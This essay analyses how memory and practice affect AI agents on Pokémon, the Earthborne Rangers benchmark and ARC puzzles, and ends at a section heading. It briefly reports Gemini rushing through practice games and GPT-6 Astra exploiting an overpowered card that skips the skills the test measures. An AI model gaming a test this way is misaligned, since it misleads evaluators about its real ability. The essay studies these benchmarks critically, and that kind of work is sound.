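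*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, a system that isn't a language model, finished the game in under a week by choosing from a list of options, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. That is an achievement for the combined system, but choosing from a menu that software has made from the screen is a different task from playing from the screen itself.

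### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from raw screenshots. The model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with more help. Anthropic did not publish how many steps or attempts this took, what it cost, or whether the agent kept notes.

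Hu tested part of the claim with a harness of about 800 lines of code. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. After every 20 turns, a summary replaced the conversation. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. It also learned from experience. After bumping into a ledge early on, it wrote that players can cross ledges only downward, and it never tried to climb one again. Hu estimates that at the same pace, finishing the game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars. The real cost could well be higher, because Mount Moon, Silph Co. and Victory Road are notorious for delaying agents.

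These results suggest that much of the help in older harnesses made up for weaknesses that Fable 5 does not have. Giving such a model a map may save it some steps, but it can now read enough of the screen to manage without one. Supplying the map in tests would hide this improvement. The map could also do harm if it is incomplete, as the navigation tool was at Mount Moon.

A model with better vision can work out where a wall is from the current screen, but it still needs memory to know which floor it searched 3,000 steps ago. For this reason, Hu kept the notes and summaries when removing every other aid. However, a stronger model may not need detailed advice about how to take notes. In a later run, described in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), Hu gave the model a blank page without the earlier rule about what to record. The model wrote its own manual and played faster than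 in FireRed, although the games differ too much to attribute the speed to the change in instructions.

Fable 5's knowledge of walkthroughs makes it hard to tell how much the notes contributed, even in these simple harnesses. If it forgets where the next gym is, it may recall the answer from training. *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) describes how Hu therefore moved the same model and harness to Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026. An unfamiliar game tests memory much better because the agent has to discover the map by playing. Running several copies from the same save, half with their notes intact and half with their notes emptied after each summary, would measure what the notes add for a model that no longer needs the other tools.

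## Repeated play of Earthborne Rangers

Models' poor vision and prior knowledge of walkthroughs complicate memory experiments in Pokémon. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, introduced EBR-bench, a benchmark that largely avoids both problems. An agent plays an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, many times in a row while taking notes. When the benchmark came out in July 2026, frontier models played no better after dozens of games than in their first. Some newer models do improve with practice.

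### Why Epoch AI chose this game

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, gets past creatures and obstacles, and pursues objectives. Few people write about the game online, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. Nearly everything happens on cards, which software can present as text, so a model's poor vision matters much less than in Pokémon. The game requires long-term planning and careful play on each turn, a combination Epoch AI wanted because models were already fairly good at short puzzle games.

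The benchmark uses only the first five in-game days of a 20- to 25-day campaign. Those five days take an experienced player two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. An agent earns a point for each of 21 objectives, which include completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering certain notable events. According to *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's regularly updated page on the benchmark, the agent gets the rules, a card lookup tool, a map and a directory for notes. It has to discover the 21 objectives for itself.

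Every playthrough covers the same five days, so an agent could gain a lot just by writing down which objectives it has found and where. Using those notes would be closer to looking things up than to learning a general skill. In this respect EBR-bench is an easy test of memory, which makes the poor results in July more surprising.

### Practice games and scored games

The agents in the July experiments played either 10 or 30 times, and they knew from the start that only the final fifth of the playthroughs counted. This gave them 8 or 24 practice games in which they could try unfamiliar strategies without losing points. If every game had counted, an agent would have had a good reason to keep using the first strategy that worked.

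A single playthrough is long enough to trigger compaction several times, so the agent needs its notes to preserve specific facts.

In its run of 30 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice games 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to get to the scored ones.

### Flat scores over 30 playthroughs

The scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over the 30 games and far below 20, the score of an experienced human player.

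Models had become better at the game over the previous year, but Epoch AI found no sign that newer models learned faster. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 because they started with higher scores, and the gain from experience remained close to zero.

Each model had only one to three runs in the July data, so the data can rule out a large improvement more reliably than a small one. Suppose an agent's score typically varies by two points from game to game. In one run of 30 games, the difference between its average scores in the first six and last six would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. In one run of ten, the same comparison using the first two and last two games would have a standard error of 2 points. An agent that learned enough to gain one objective could therefore easily appear to have learned nothing, though improvement from beginner to expert would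 be obvious. Epoch AI also warns that the differences between models are noisy, and that GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5.

### Too much fatigue and too few decks

Most of the agents' tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards.

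| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | about 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | about 27 |

The deck has 24 cards, and the figures fit a simple formula in which one card leaves it every round in addition to those lost to fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round).

Epoch AI describes the two models as closer to random play than to the expert. They are about halfway from random play to the expert in fatigue, but only a quarter of the way in rounds. Rounds are the more useful measure because the player needs them to complete objectives. Under the formula, each further reduction in fatigue also adds more rounds than the last. Going from 3.5 to 2.5 adds about one and a half rounds per day, while going from 2.1 to 1.1 adds nearly four.

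The expert first deals with whatever is causing fatigue, using few resources, and then pursues objectives. The agents often went straight for the objectives and let the creatures fatigue them. This lesson would fit in a one-sentence note and apply to every game, yet the agents didn't improve at it. Either they failed to write it down or they failed to act on it, and their scores alone can't show which.

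(One apparent improvement was misleading. Gemini took very little fatigue in the four games it rushed through, because it had found ways to end the day without any.)

The agents also tried too few decks. The player builds a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice as high a score as the worst. Even a coarse classification by four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles gives 32 types of deck. Depending on the model, agents used their most common type in half to all of their practice games. Newer models did not try more decks, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8.

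An agent that plays the same deck 24 times may collect good advice about that deck, but even if it takes excellent notes, it will have no evidence about the other decks.

### Supplying the notes

To find out whether the agents would do better with good notes, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. Unlike in the main test, the agent only has to use the advice, not discover it or write it down.

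Besides the usual memory gain from an agent's own notes, there is now a second one to measure:

gain from supplied notes = S(supplied notes) − S(no notes).

Suppose an agent scores 5 without notes, 5 after practising with its own notes, and 8 with an expert's guide. It can use good advice to some extent, but it hasn't written any in its own notes. If it had also scored 5 with the guide, better note-taking would be unlikely to help until it got better at using notes. If it had scored 8 with its own notes, they would be about as useful to it as the expert's guide.

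The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, compared with ten playthroughs in the basic setup. Epoch AI considers this gain modest, given that the guide was essentially an answer key. In the example, the agent with the guide would still be 12 points below the expert, so most of the gap would come from something other than missing advice. An agent can know that fatigue is dangerous and still not know which creature to deal with on a particular turn.

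Later in July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to a high score. The new guide raised scores by more than the old one had, so flaws in the notes probably explain some of what had looked like an inability to use them. But the new guide also changed what the test measures, since following a list of steps takes less judgement than applying general advice.

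Comparing play with a supplied guide to play with an agent's own notes still doesn't isolate how well the agent writes notes. Its notes may be poor because it never tried a good deck, because it misunderstood why it lost, or because it understood the lesson but recorded it badly. To separate the first problem from the other two, one agent could write a guide from the complete records of another's games, and a third agent could play with that guide. Epoch AI has suggested a related experiment in which agents would learn from transcripts of expert human games.

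Epoch AI also suggested there may be a period when agents can play better with someone else's notes but can't write such notes themselves. The July models roughly fit that description. In that situation, a company using agents would benefit more from a handbook written by an experienced employee than from letting the agent build up its own.

### Ten playthroughs against two

A learning curve is an awkward way to measure memory, because an agent may deliberately try bad strategies during practice. In late July, Epoch AI introduced a more direct measure, the ablated learning score. One group of agents plays the usual long run. Another gets only two playthroughs and must score as highly as possible immediately. For both groups, only the better of the final two games counts:

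learning score = best of final two after practice − best of two without practice.

Taking the better of two games in both groups stops the practised agents from benefiting because they had more attempts, but it also favours agents whose scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two games is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. An agent whose standard deviation rose from 2 to 4 points during practice would gain about 1.1 points on this measure without playing any better on average.

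The short run isn't a true stateless baseline either. Its agents can still take notes and compact their context, so they may learn something in the first game that helps in the second. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, recommended turning off notes or compaction, but Epoch AI decided this would be impractical for such long games. The learning score therefore leaves out whatever an agent learns within its first two games, so it probably understates the effect of experience.

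The auditors praised the game but thought the benchmark was "under-eliciting" the models' ability to learn. They found contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in the agents' notes, and suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether a model reorganises its notes unprompted. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from what the model could do with a little help. Nobody knows whether a sentence like the one that helped Sonnet 4.6 so much in Anthropic's database test would have produced a rising curve in July.

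### When compaction matters as much as advice

The compaction threshold is how much text an agent can accumulate before a summary replaces it. Epoch AI first set it at 250,000 tokens, then raised it to about 90% of each model's context window, and compared the two settings in August. The last column shows the published percentages as numbers of objectives.

| Model | Better setting | Difference (percentage points) | Difference (objectives) |
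|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 250,000 tokens | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 90% of the window | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 250,000 tokens | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 250,000 tokens | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 250,000 tokens | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This setting mattered about as much as the original strategy guide for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, but it affected them in opposite directions, so giving every model the same threshold can change their ranking. Epoch AI now uses 250,000 tokens for all models except the Fable series, which gets the higher threshold. The July launch used the lower threshold, which was better for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so too little context probably doesn't explain their flat curves.

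Other features of the harness could still have held the agents back. The July tests used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. In a few informal experiments, Epoch AI also tried Claude Code, Codex and access to code execution, but saw no significant improvement. In September it added a version in which one agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game, hoping that several agents would explore more strategies than one that kept repeating itself. Each developer's models also use that developer's own compaction method where one is available, so a difference between Claude and GPT may partly reflect how well each company's software summarises a game.

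### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a winning strategy that earlier models had missed. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's designers, reports that Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this a creative way to break the benchmark. The card let Astra avoid much of the fatigue management and careful travel that the game is supposed to test.

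On September 22, 2026, Epoch AI banned the card from the default version. The best human player had used it too, and finding such a card is a legitimate result of practice. But once an agent knows about it, further games reveal little about whether it can learn anything else. A perfect score also doesn't show when Astra found the trick. If it recognised the card's value on first reading the rules, its success came from general ability rather than experience. Comparing long and short runs with the card allowed would help distinguish the two.

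Epoch AI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without the card and replaced their published scores. Astra's published score also comes from games without it. Older models keep their earlier scores because banning the card made no significant difference in tests on several models.

### The leaderboard and the original conclusion

A model's leaderboard score is now the percentage of the 21 objectives it completes in the better of its two scored games, and this score is sampled five times. According to Epoch AI, frontier models since Astra's release have scored higher on average than the median human and have occasionally matched the best human. The July finding that AI was far below human experts is therefore out of date.

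The human comparison is also much better than it was in July, when the expert score of 20 came from one experienced player looking back on a recent game. Epoch AI has since paid 15 people with varying experience to play for up to 60 hours each, using an interface similar to the agents'. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 scored 21. They all played before the card ban, so newer models have to match human scores without a card that the best human used.

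Small score differences between old and new models on the leaderboard are weak evidence that one model is better. Some of the oldest scores are averages of the final fifth of games, while newer ones are the better of two scores. With a standard deviation of 2 points, taking the better of two would by itself add about one objective. For many models tested during the summer, the leaderboard also uses the better result from two compaction settings, an advantage newer models don't have.

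Better scores don't prove better learning, as the July results showed. The evidence on learning has changed as well:

| Period | Models | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No visible improvement over 30 games |
| By October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 more objectives after 10 games than after 2, in one setting |
| By October 2026 | Other frontier models | 2 to 3 more objectives |
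| Latest results | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 | Substantial improvement over 10 games |

The last row comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which describes those three models as the first to improve substantially. The 5 objectives for Opus 5.5 need not contradict this, because they are the result in only one of several settings. The others include games with the card allowed and teams of agents.

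The best models now improve at this game with practice. The earlier conclusion that AI doesn't was fair for the models available in July. The newer results also make it unlikely that the benchmark's design prevented agents from learning, which was a reasonable suspicion while every curve was flat.

Familiarity with the game is a less convincing explanation for the change. Epoch AI expected that focused training on Earthborne Rangers or similar games could raise scores, and a developer might have done this since July. But a model that already knew the objectives and the best decks would also do well in a two-game run, which would tend to lower its learning score. Training models to take and use notes could raise the learning score, and would really improve their ability to learn.

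The comparison "almost as much as humans" should be read with care, because Epoch AI measured learning differently for people and agents. It can't erase a person's memory, so it compares the person's last two games with their first two. People knew that their early games wouldn't count and may have tried less hard to score in them, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI read the game records and found that people had made an honest effort from the beginning, so this effect is probably small.

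### Abilities that appear after release

Epoch AI is interested in learning partly because of safety. It points out that if a model can pick up new skills while people use it, it is harder to know before release whether the model has dangerous capabilities. A developer might decide that a new model is safe to release because it fails at some stage of a cyberattack. The weights would stay the same after release, but an agent that kept notes on its failed attempts could succeed a month later. It could also pass the notes to other agents, so they wouldn't have to repeat the failures.

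The July results made this problem look distant, at least for unfamiliar tasks as complicated as this game. The results for Opus 5.5 and later models make it more pressing. It is uncertain how far these results apply to dangerous tasks, because a board game lets an agent start again without penalty and gives it a good idea of how well it did. Someone attacking a real computer network might be caught after one mistake.

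Developers could include practice in their own tests by giving an agent many attempts and letting it keep its notes between them, but this quickly gets expensive. Epoch AI stopped running 18 playthroughs as standard because they cost much more than ten and had shown little extra benefit. A customer's agent could easily practise for longer than any such test.

Testers could also supply an expert's notes, as in the strategy-guide experiment. This is cheaper and gives an early indication of what a model could do if it, or another agent, learned the same things. But if the model still failed with the notes, that would be only limited reassurance. The result depends on how good the notes are, since Epoch AI's second guide helped more than its first, and an agent might still find a method that the experts left out.

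## Saved knowledge on ARC puzzles

An agent that replays Earthborne Rangers can raise its score just by noting where the objectives are, which wouldn't help it in any other game. Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, make it easier to tell that kind of improvement from a more general one. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every cell becomes a larger block. Each puzzle has its own rule, but many rules share parts, such as counting, sorting or moving objects. Memory could therefore help an agent solve a repeated puzzle by keeping its rule, or a new puzzle by keeping useful parts of earlier rules.

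The first two editions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of such grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

### Storing concepts instead of solutions

Ho, Si and colleagues (2025), in *ARCMEMO*, tested whether ideas from solved puzzles help with new ones. A note that records a whole solution is seldom useful again. One of their early notes combined counting, drawing columns and sorting, while a new puzzle might need only the sorting. Their system, ArcMemo, therefore stores each idea separately, like a function in a program. The entry for sorting objects leaves the sorting criterion open, so it can apply to many puzzles. Before each puzzle, a reasoning model looks through the stored ideas and picks those that seem relevant.

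Under the official scoring, which allows two attempts per puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 55.17 on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without memory and 59.33 with ArcMemo, which picks relevant concepts from a stored collection. The gain is about four puzzles, which is 7.5% of the starting score and 9% of the possible improvement. The score without memory had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so luck may account for part of the gain. Picking relevant concepts also mattered, because the score fell back to 55.17 when the model saw every stored concept.

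A model derived these concepts from solutions people had written to 160 other puzzles, and the memory stayed fixed during the test. The 7.5% therefore measures the value of supplied knowledge rather than the agent's own experience. The hand-written skills in *AgenticSTS* and Epoch AI's strategy guide were also supplied knowledge, but unlike the strategy guide, these concepts came from different puzzles than the ones in the test.

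### Fixed and updating memory with equal attempts

To test whether the agent could also learn from its own solutions, Ho and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler ArcMemo design. Both started with the same concepts and used the same model. After each attempt, the harness ran the agent's program on the puzzle's example pairs, and if the program failed, the agent could use the result to try again. One version kept its memory fixed, while the other added concepts from its new solutions after every ten puzzles.

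| Extra attempts | Fixed memory | Updating memory | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 56.67 | 56.00 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 65.67 | 65.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 67.67 | 70.00 | +2.33 |

With two extra attempts, the updating agent's score rose by 14 points. The fixed agent, which stored nothing new, gained 11 points from the same extra attempts. Most of the updating agent's improvement therefore came from more computation, meaning more chances to think, run a program and correct it. Only the difference between the columns can be evidence that the newly stored knowledge helped.

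Ho and colleagues conclude that updating the memory helps, but the evidence is weak. The updating agent finished ahead by about two puzzles in 100, less than the fixed agent's standard deviation of 2.5 points, and it did slightly worse with fewer attempts. They suggest that the benefit takes several passes to appear because solutions from an early pass become concepts that help with other puzzles later, which is plausible. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that constant updating can do harm.

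Giving both versions the same number of attempts also doesn't guarantee equal computation. Writing new concepts takes extra model calls, and a longer list of concepts may lengthen the agent's reasoning. A stricter control would give both versions the same number of tokens.

In a separate comparison, Ho and colleagues checked whether memory could explain success on individual puzzles. They compared ArcMemo without its selection step to an older system that keeps one continuously revised summary, and each solved five puzzles that the other didn't. All five of ArcMemo's extra solutions used ideas from its memory, but only two of the older system's five did. In samples this small, some apparent memory gains are probably lucky attempts.

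ARC-AGI-1 is no longer suitable for repeating this experiment with the best models. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, now lists several of them at 98.5% on its official leaderboard, *Results*, so memory could add at most 1.5 points.

### Skills that Continual Harness saves during a game

An agent has more use for memory in ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, explains that the agent gets neither instructions nor a goal and has to discover both by acting. Each game has several levels, and later ones usually add new elements to what came before, so what the agent learns on the first level can save it many moves on the fifth. The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people take when playing for the first time. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that reasoning, tool calls and retries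 don't count.

Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that starts each game with no prior knowledge of it. As it plays, the agent edits its instructions, a list of facts, a set of saved programs called skills, and specialised helper agents. From time to time, and whenever the agent loses or completes a level, a separate model call rereads the record of the game and revises all four. Each fact has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), so the agent is less likely to mistake a guess for a rule.

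Karten's team compared it with a version of Hermes, another agent harness that can save skills, on the 25 public games. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness but scored less than half as much because it needed so many actions. Karten attributes the difference mainly to saved skills, which produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes wrote similar programs but kept almost none of them. Only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory.

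Part of the difference comes from the stopping rules. Continual Harness had to stop a game after using more than five times as many actions as people on a level, so a completed level could never push its average above five times the human count. Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions, and every level it eventually completed by trial and error raised its average. The longer limit also helps explain Hermes's higher cost, but it can't explain the whole gap in scores, because a level completed very slowly adds little to the score.

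A high rate of skill use also doesn't prove that saving the skills caused the higher score. An agent that had to write each program again might have played just as well but needed more thinking, which the score doesn't count. Karten's team could test this by deleting the skills after each level and leaving the rest of the harness unchanged.

### Logs and executable models of a game

Other harnesses scored far higher on the same 25 public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Developers reported most of the leaderboard's results themselves.

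| Entry | What the agent keeps | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tycho | One growing conversation per game and, if needed, an executable model of the game | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Every frame, with rules that must reproduce the recorded history | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | An executable model of the game in Python | 99.0% | $400 |
| NOOA | Reusable code, with lessons in memory or text files | 85.1% | $332 |
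| TELL | Confirmed facts in one text file | 43.9% | $1,406 |
| OpenClaw | Memory, with tools for running code | 5.2% | $2,912 |

An executable model is a program that predicts what the game will do. Suppose an agent presses "right" and a block moves two squares. The agent writes a function that moves the block two squares to the right, then runs it on every frame it has recorded. If a wall stopped the block after one square in an earlier frame, the prediction is wrong, and the agent has to add a rule about walls. Once the program reproduces every recorded frame, the agent can use it to search for a winning series of moves and play only those moves in the real game.

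Errors are easier to find in a saved program than in ordinary notes, because a program that predicts the wrong frame fails the check. The agent at Mount Moon in Pokémon, which relied on a written note, could explain away evidence that the note was wrong. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* describes a team whose first agent kept its memory as prose, condensing 2,416 entries into 106, and whose later agents kept scripts that they could test against the recorded history.

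The method also suits the scoring rule, which counts real moves but not simulated ones. But it doesn't guarantee a good result. DreamTeam, which also builds an executable model, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. The leaderboard usually doesn't identify the underlying model, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference between entries comes from what they store.

### Near-perfect scores and official results

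Some models have scores both with and without an elaborate harness. ARC Prize runs the official tests on unpublished games, while outside developers normally use the public ones.

| Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | Private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier reasoning kept, with compaction | Public | 38.3% |
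| GPT-5.6 | Agent with notes from repeated play | Public | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official harness | Private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands harness | Presumably public | 99.95% |

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* presents the last two results as a measure of how much intelligence is lost without a harness, but the two setups differ in much more than memory. ARC Prize's official tests don't let the model run code by default, so a harness that does may help the model calculate and run simulations as well as keep notes.

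OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model's output also fell to a sixth of what it had been, so the improvement didn't come from extra thinking. Before the change, the model had been using much of its effort to work out the same game again.

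ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even better comparison, because both setups used the same private games. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, Astra scored 54.8% at high reasoning effort. With its reasoning kept and compaction turned on, it scored 99.9% at the same effort for less than half the cost ($18,817 instead of $40,705). Each score comes from a single run, but the gap is too large to be luck. Astra's notes evidently left out much of what it needed, which is consistent with how well full histories worked in CL-Bench. Both setups carry information forward within a game, so the 45-point difference measures the gain from a better way of doing that, not the total value of memory.

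The 100% for GPT-5.6 depends on a different advantage. *Learning Machines* (Bedi, 2026) describes agents that played the public games repeatedly and learned from each run. Other models then received what the agents had learned. Using GPT-5.6's manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42, slightly above the human score of 95.4 given in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026). This shows that one model can use another's notes, but not whether the notes help with unfamiliar games, since the manuals covered the same games Gemini played. The human baseline comes from people playing for the first time.

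Developers can also tune a harness to the public games without saving notes from them, by watching the agent fail, changing the prompt or tools, and trying again. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an extreme case from tests with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

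ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the private ones, so a harness that hadn't been tuned to the public games should do at least as well on the private set. Running the top community entries on the private games would be a fair test, preferably with equal limits on money, attempts and tools. Chollet similarly rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

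The gap between public and official scores has since almost disappeared for the best models. In November 2026, official scores reached 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6's official score is the one with its reasoning kept, so the newer scores probably come from similar setups. As in Pokémon, strong models no longer need the elaborate harnesses that helped their predecessors.

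### An identical copy with its memory wiped

None of these comparisons removes only the memory. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) remove only the memory by running every agent alongside a stateless baseline, an identical copy whose saved state they wipe before each puzzle.

The main test uses 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule appears eight times, with a new grid every time, so an agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. The agent sees a label for the rule and one input grid. It can request up to eight example pairs and submit up to eight wrong answers. Each example pair or wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget, and failing the puzzle uses all 16. An agent that requests three example pairs and gives one wrong answer before succeeding uses 4 points, or 25% of its budget.

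After these 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the memory and give the agent two final tests, one with new grids for the 25 known rules and one with 100 puzzles whose rules it has never met. On each test, they calculate

share saved = (cost of wiped copy − cost of agent) / cost of wiped copy.

A small version of this experiment used freshly generated levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of the levels on its own and 65.8% with an agent harness called prime-agent. A copy of the harness with its memory wiped before each level also solved 65.8%, so none of the 40-percentage-point gain came from what the harness carried between levels. A harness's score is therefore little evidence of how much its memory helps. Continual Harness and the top community entries store different things and might give a different result, but their developers would need to test a wiped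 copy to show that memory accounts for any of their advantage.

### Cheaper repetition of known puzzles

On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, most of the work used two fairly small models, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model and method | Saved on known rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM, prime-agent with default settings | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, no harness, but with past examples replayed | 44% | −2% |
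| GLM, prime-agent told to keep one program per rule | 74% | 7% |
| GLM, programs saved and run automatically | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen, prime-agent with default settings | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, prime-agent with all of GLM's saved files in its prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Qwen, weights trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

The second row is a useful minimum because it involves no notes or learning. The software just shows the model the examples it has already obtained. With default settings, prime-agent saved less than this. Over three complete runs, GLM's saving on known rules averaged 25%, still only about half of what replaying the examples saved.

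By the end, GLM had stored the necessary knowledge in 106 notes, with at least one for each of the 25 rules. But prime-agent displayed at most six notes at the start of each puzzle, and it chose them before the agent knew which puzzle was coming. In 154 cases, GLM returned to a rule for which it already had a note, but that note was displayed in only 40 of them.

| Returns to a rule with a saved note | Number | Examples bought per puzzle | Budget used | Solved |
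|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Note displayed | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% | 40 |
| Note not displayed | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7% | 108 |

When the harness didn't display the note, GLM used almost as much of its budget on returning puzzles as the copy with its memory wiped, which used 24.7%. GLM could have searched the other notes itself, but it searched or read its memory store on only 43 of the 154 times a puzzle returned.

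If every return had used as little of the budget as those 40, the average share used would have fallen from about 20% to 11%. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the 40 weren't a random sample. Some rules had as many as nine notes, which presumably made them more likely to appear among the six, and those rules may have been easier to describe or use.

Memory mostly helped GLM solve puzzles with fewer examples or mistakes, since it still solved 108 of the 114 puzzles for which it didn't see its note. A company that pays for each example or mistake would value the saving, but memory didn't enable GLM to solve many puzzles it couldn't solve before.

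Lenton and colleagues found that memory failed in other ways when GPT-6 Luna used three harnesses. In prime-agent, Luna never marked any notes for use in later sessions, so they all disappeared. Hermes loaded its saved skills on nearly every return, but they contained mostly general advice. When told to save generously, OpenClaw wrote 47 to 84 notes per run, but it opened one named after the current puzzle on only one of 329 recorded returns. Telling Luna to keep one working program per puzzle, as described earlier, helped in all three harnesses.

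An experiment with Qwen separates poor notes from poor retrieval more clearly. GLM played the whole sequence and stored a program for each rule, and Qwen then used GLM's files. On known rules, Qwen saved 1% without instructions on where to look, 34% with instructions to look in the right folder, and 64% with all 71 files in its prompt. The stored knowledge was essentially the same each time, so testing only the first setup would have made good notes look useless.

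### Success on new puzzles

The same 71 files saved Qwen only 2% on new rules, which is indistinguishable from zero. GLM's own notes saved little more. After many more test runs, Lenton and colleagues measured a saving of 8% for prime-agent with default settings, which is small but probably real.

This isn't surprising, because a program that solves one puzzle seldom solves another. Shared parts should transfer better, as in ArcMemo, and the 25 rules do share parts with the new ones. Lenton and colleagues therefore told GLM to build a library of small, reusable functions. It saved 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs only called one function that contained the whole solution. They then gave GLM a ready-made library of the 131 functions from which the known rules were built. GLM used them on fewer than one puzzle in ten and saved nothing.

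Training Qwen's weights did help with new rules, reducing its costs by 29%. Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a simpler setup. The trained model solved 47 to 52, so it had also learned something about the puzzles. The comparison between weights and notes is uneven, however, because training used about 21 million tokens of GLM's replies, including its reasoning, while the 71 files contained about 89,000 tokens of finished programs, examples and notes.

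ArcMemo's modest success on new puzzles doesn't contradict these results, because the two tests measure different things. Ho and colleagues gave the agent all the example pairs and counted correct solutions. In Continual-ARC, the agent spends points on examples, and it needs at least one to find out what a new rule does. With the ready-made library, GLM would have had to solve puzzles from fewer examples to save many points. Without the library, it spent 1.86 of its 2.60 points per new puzzle on examples, so even if the functions had eliminated all other spending, they would have saved only 28%.

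## Varying the model and the memory system separately

Continual-ARC measured memory's contribution by comparing each agent with a copy whose memory had been wiped. To find out whether that contribution depends on the model, experimenters have to vary the model and the memory system separately. Many published results, including one of the best-known figures for Anthropic's memory tool, come from experiments that changed several things at once.

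### Two features behind one percentage

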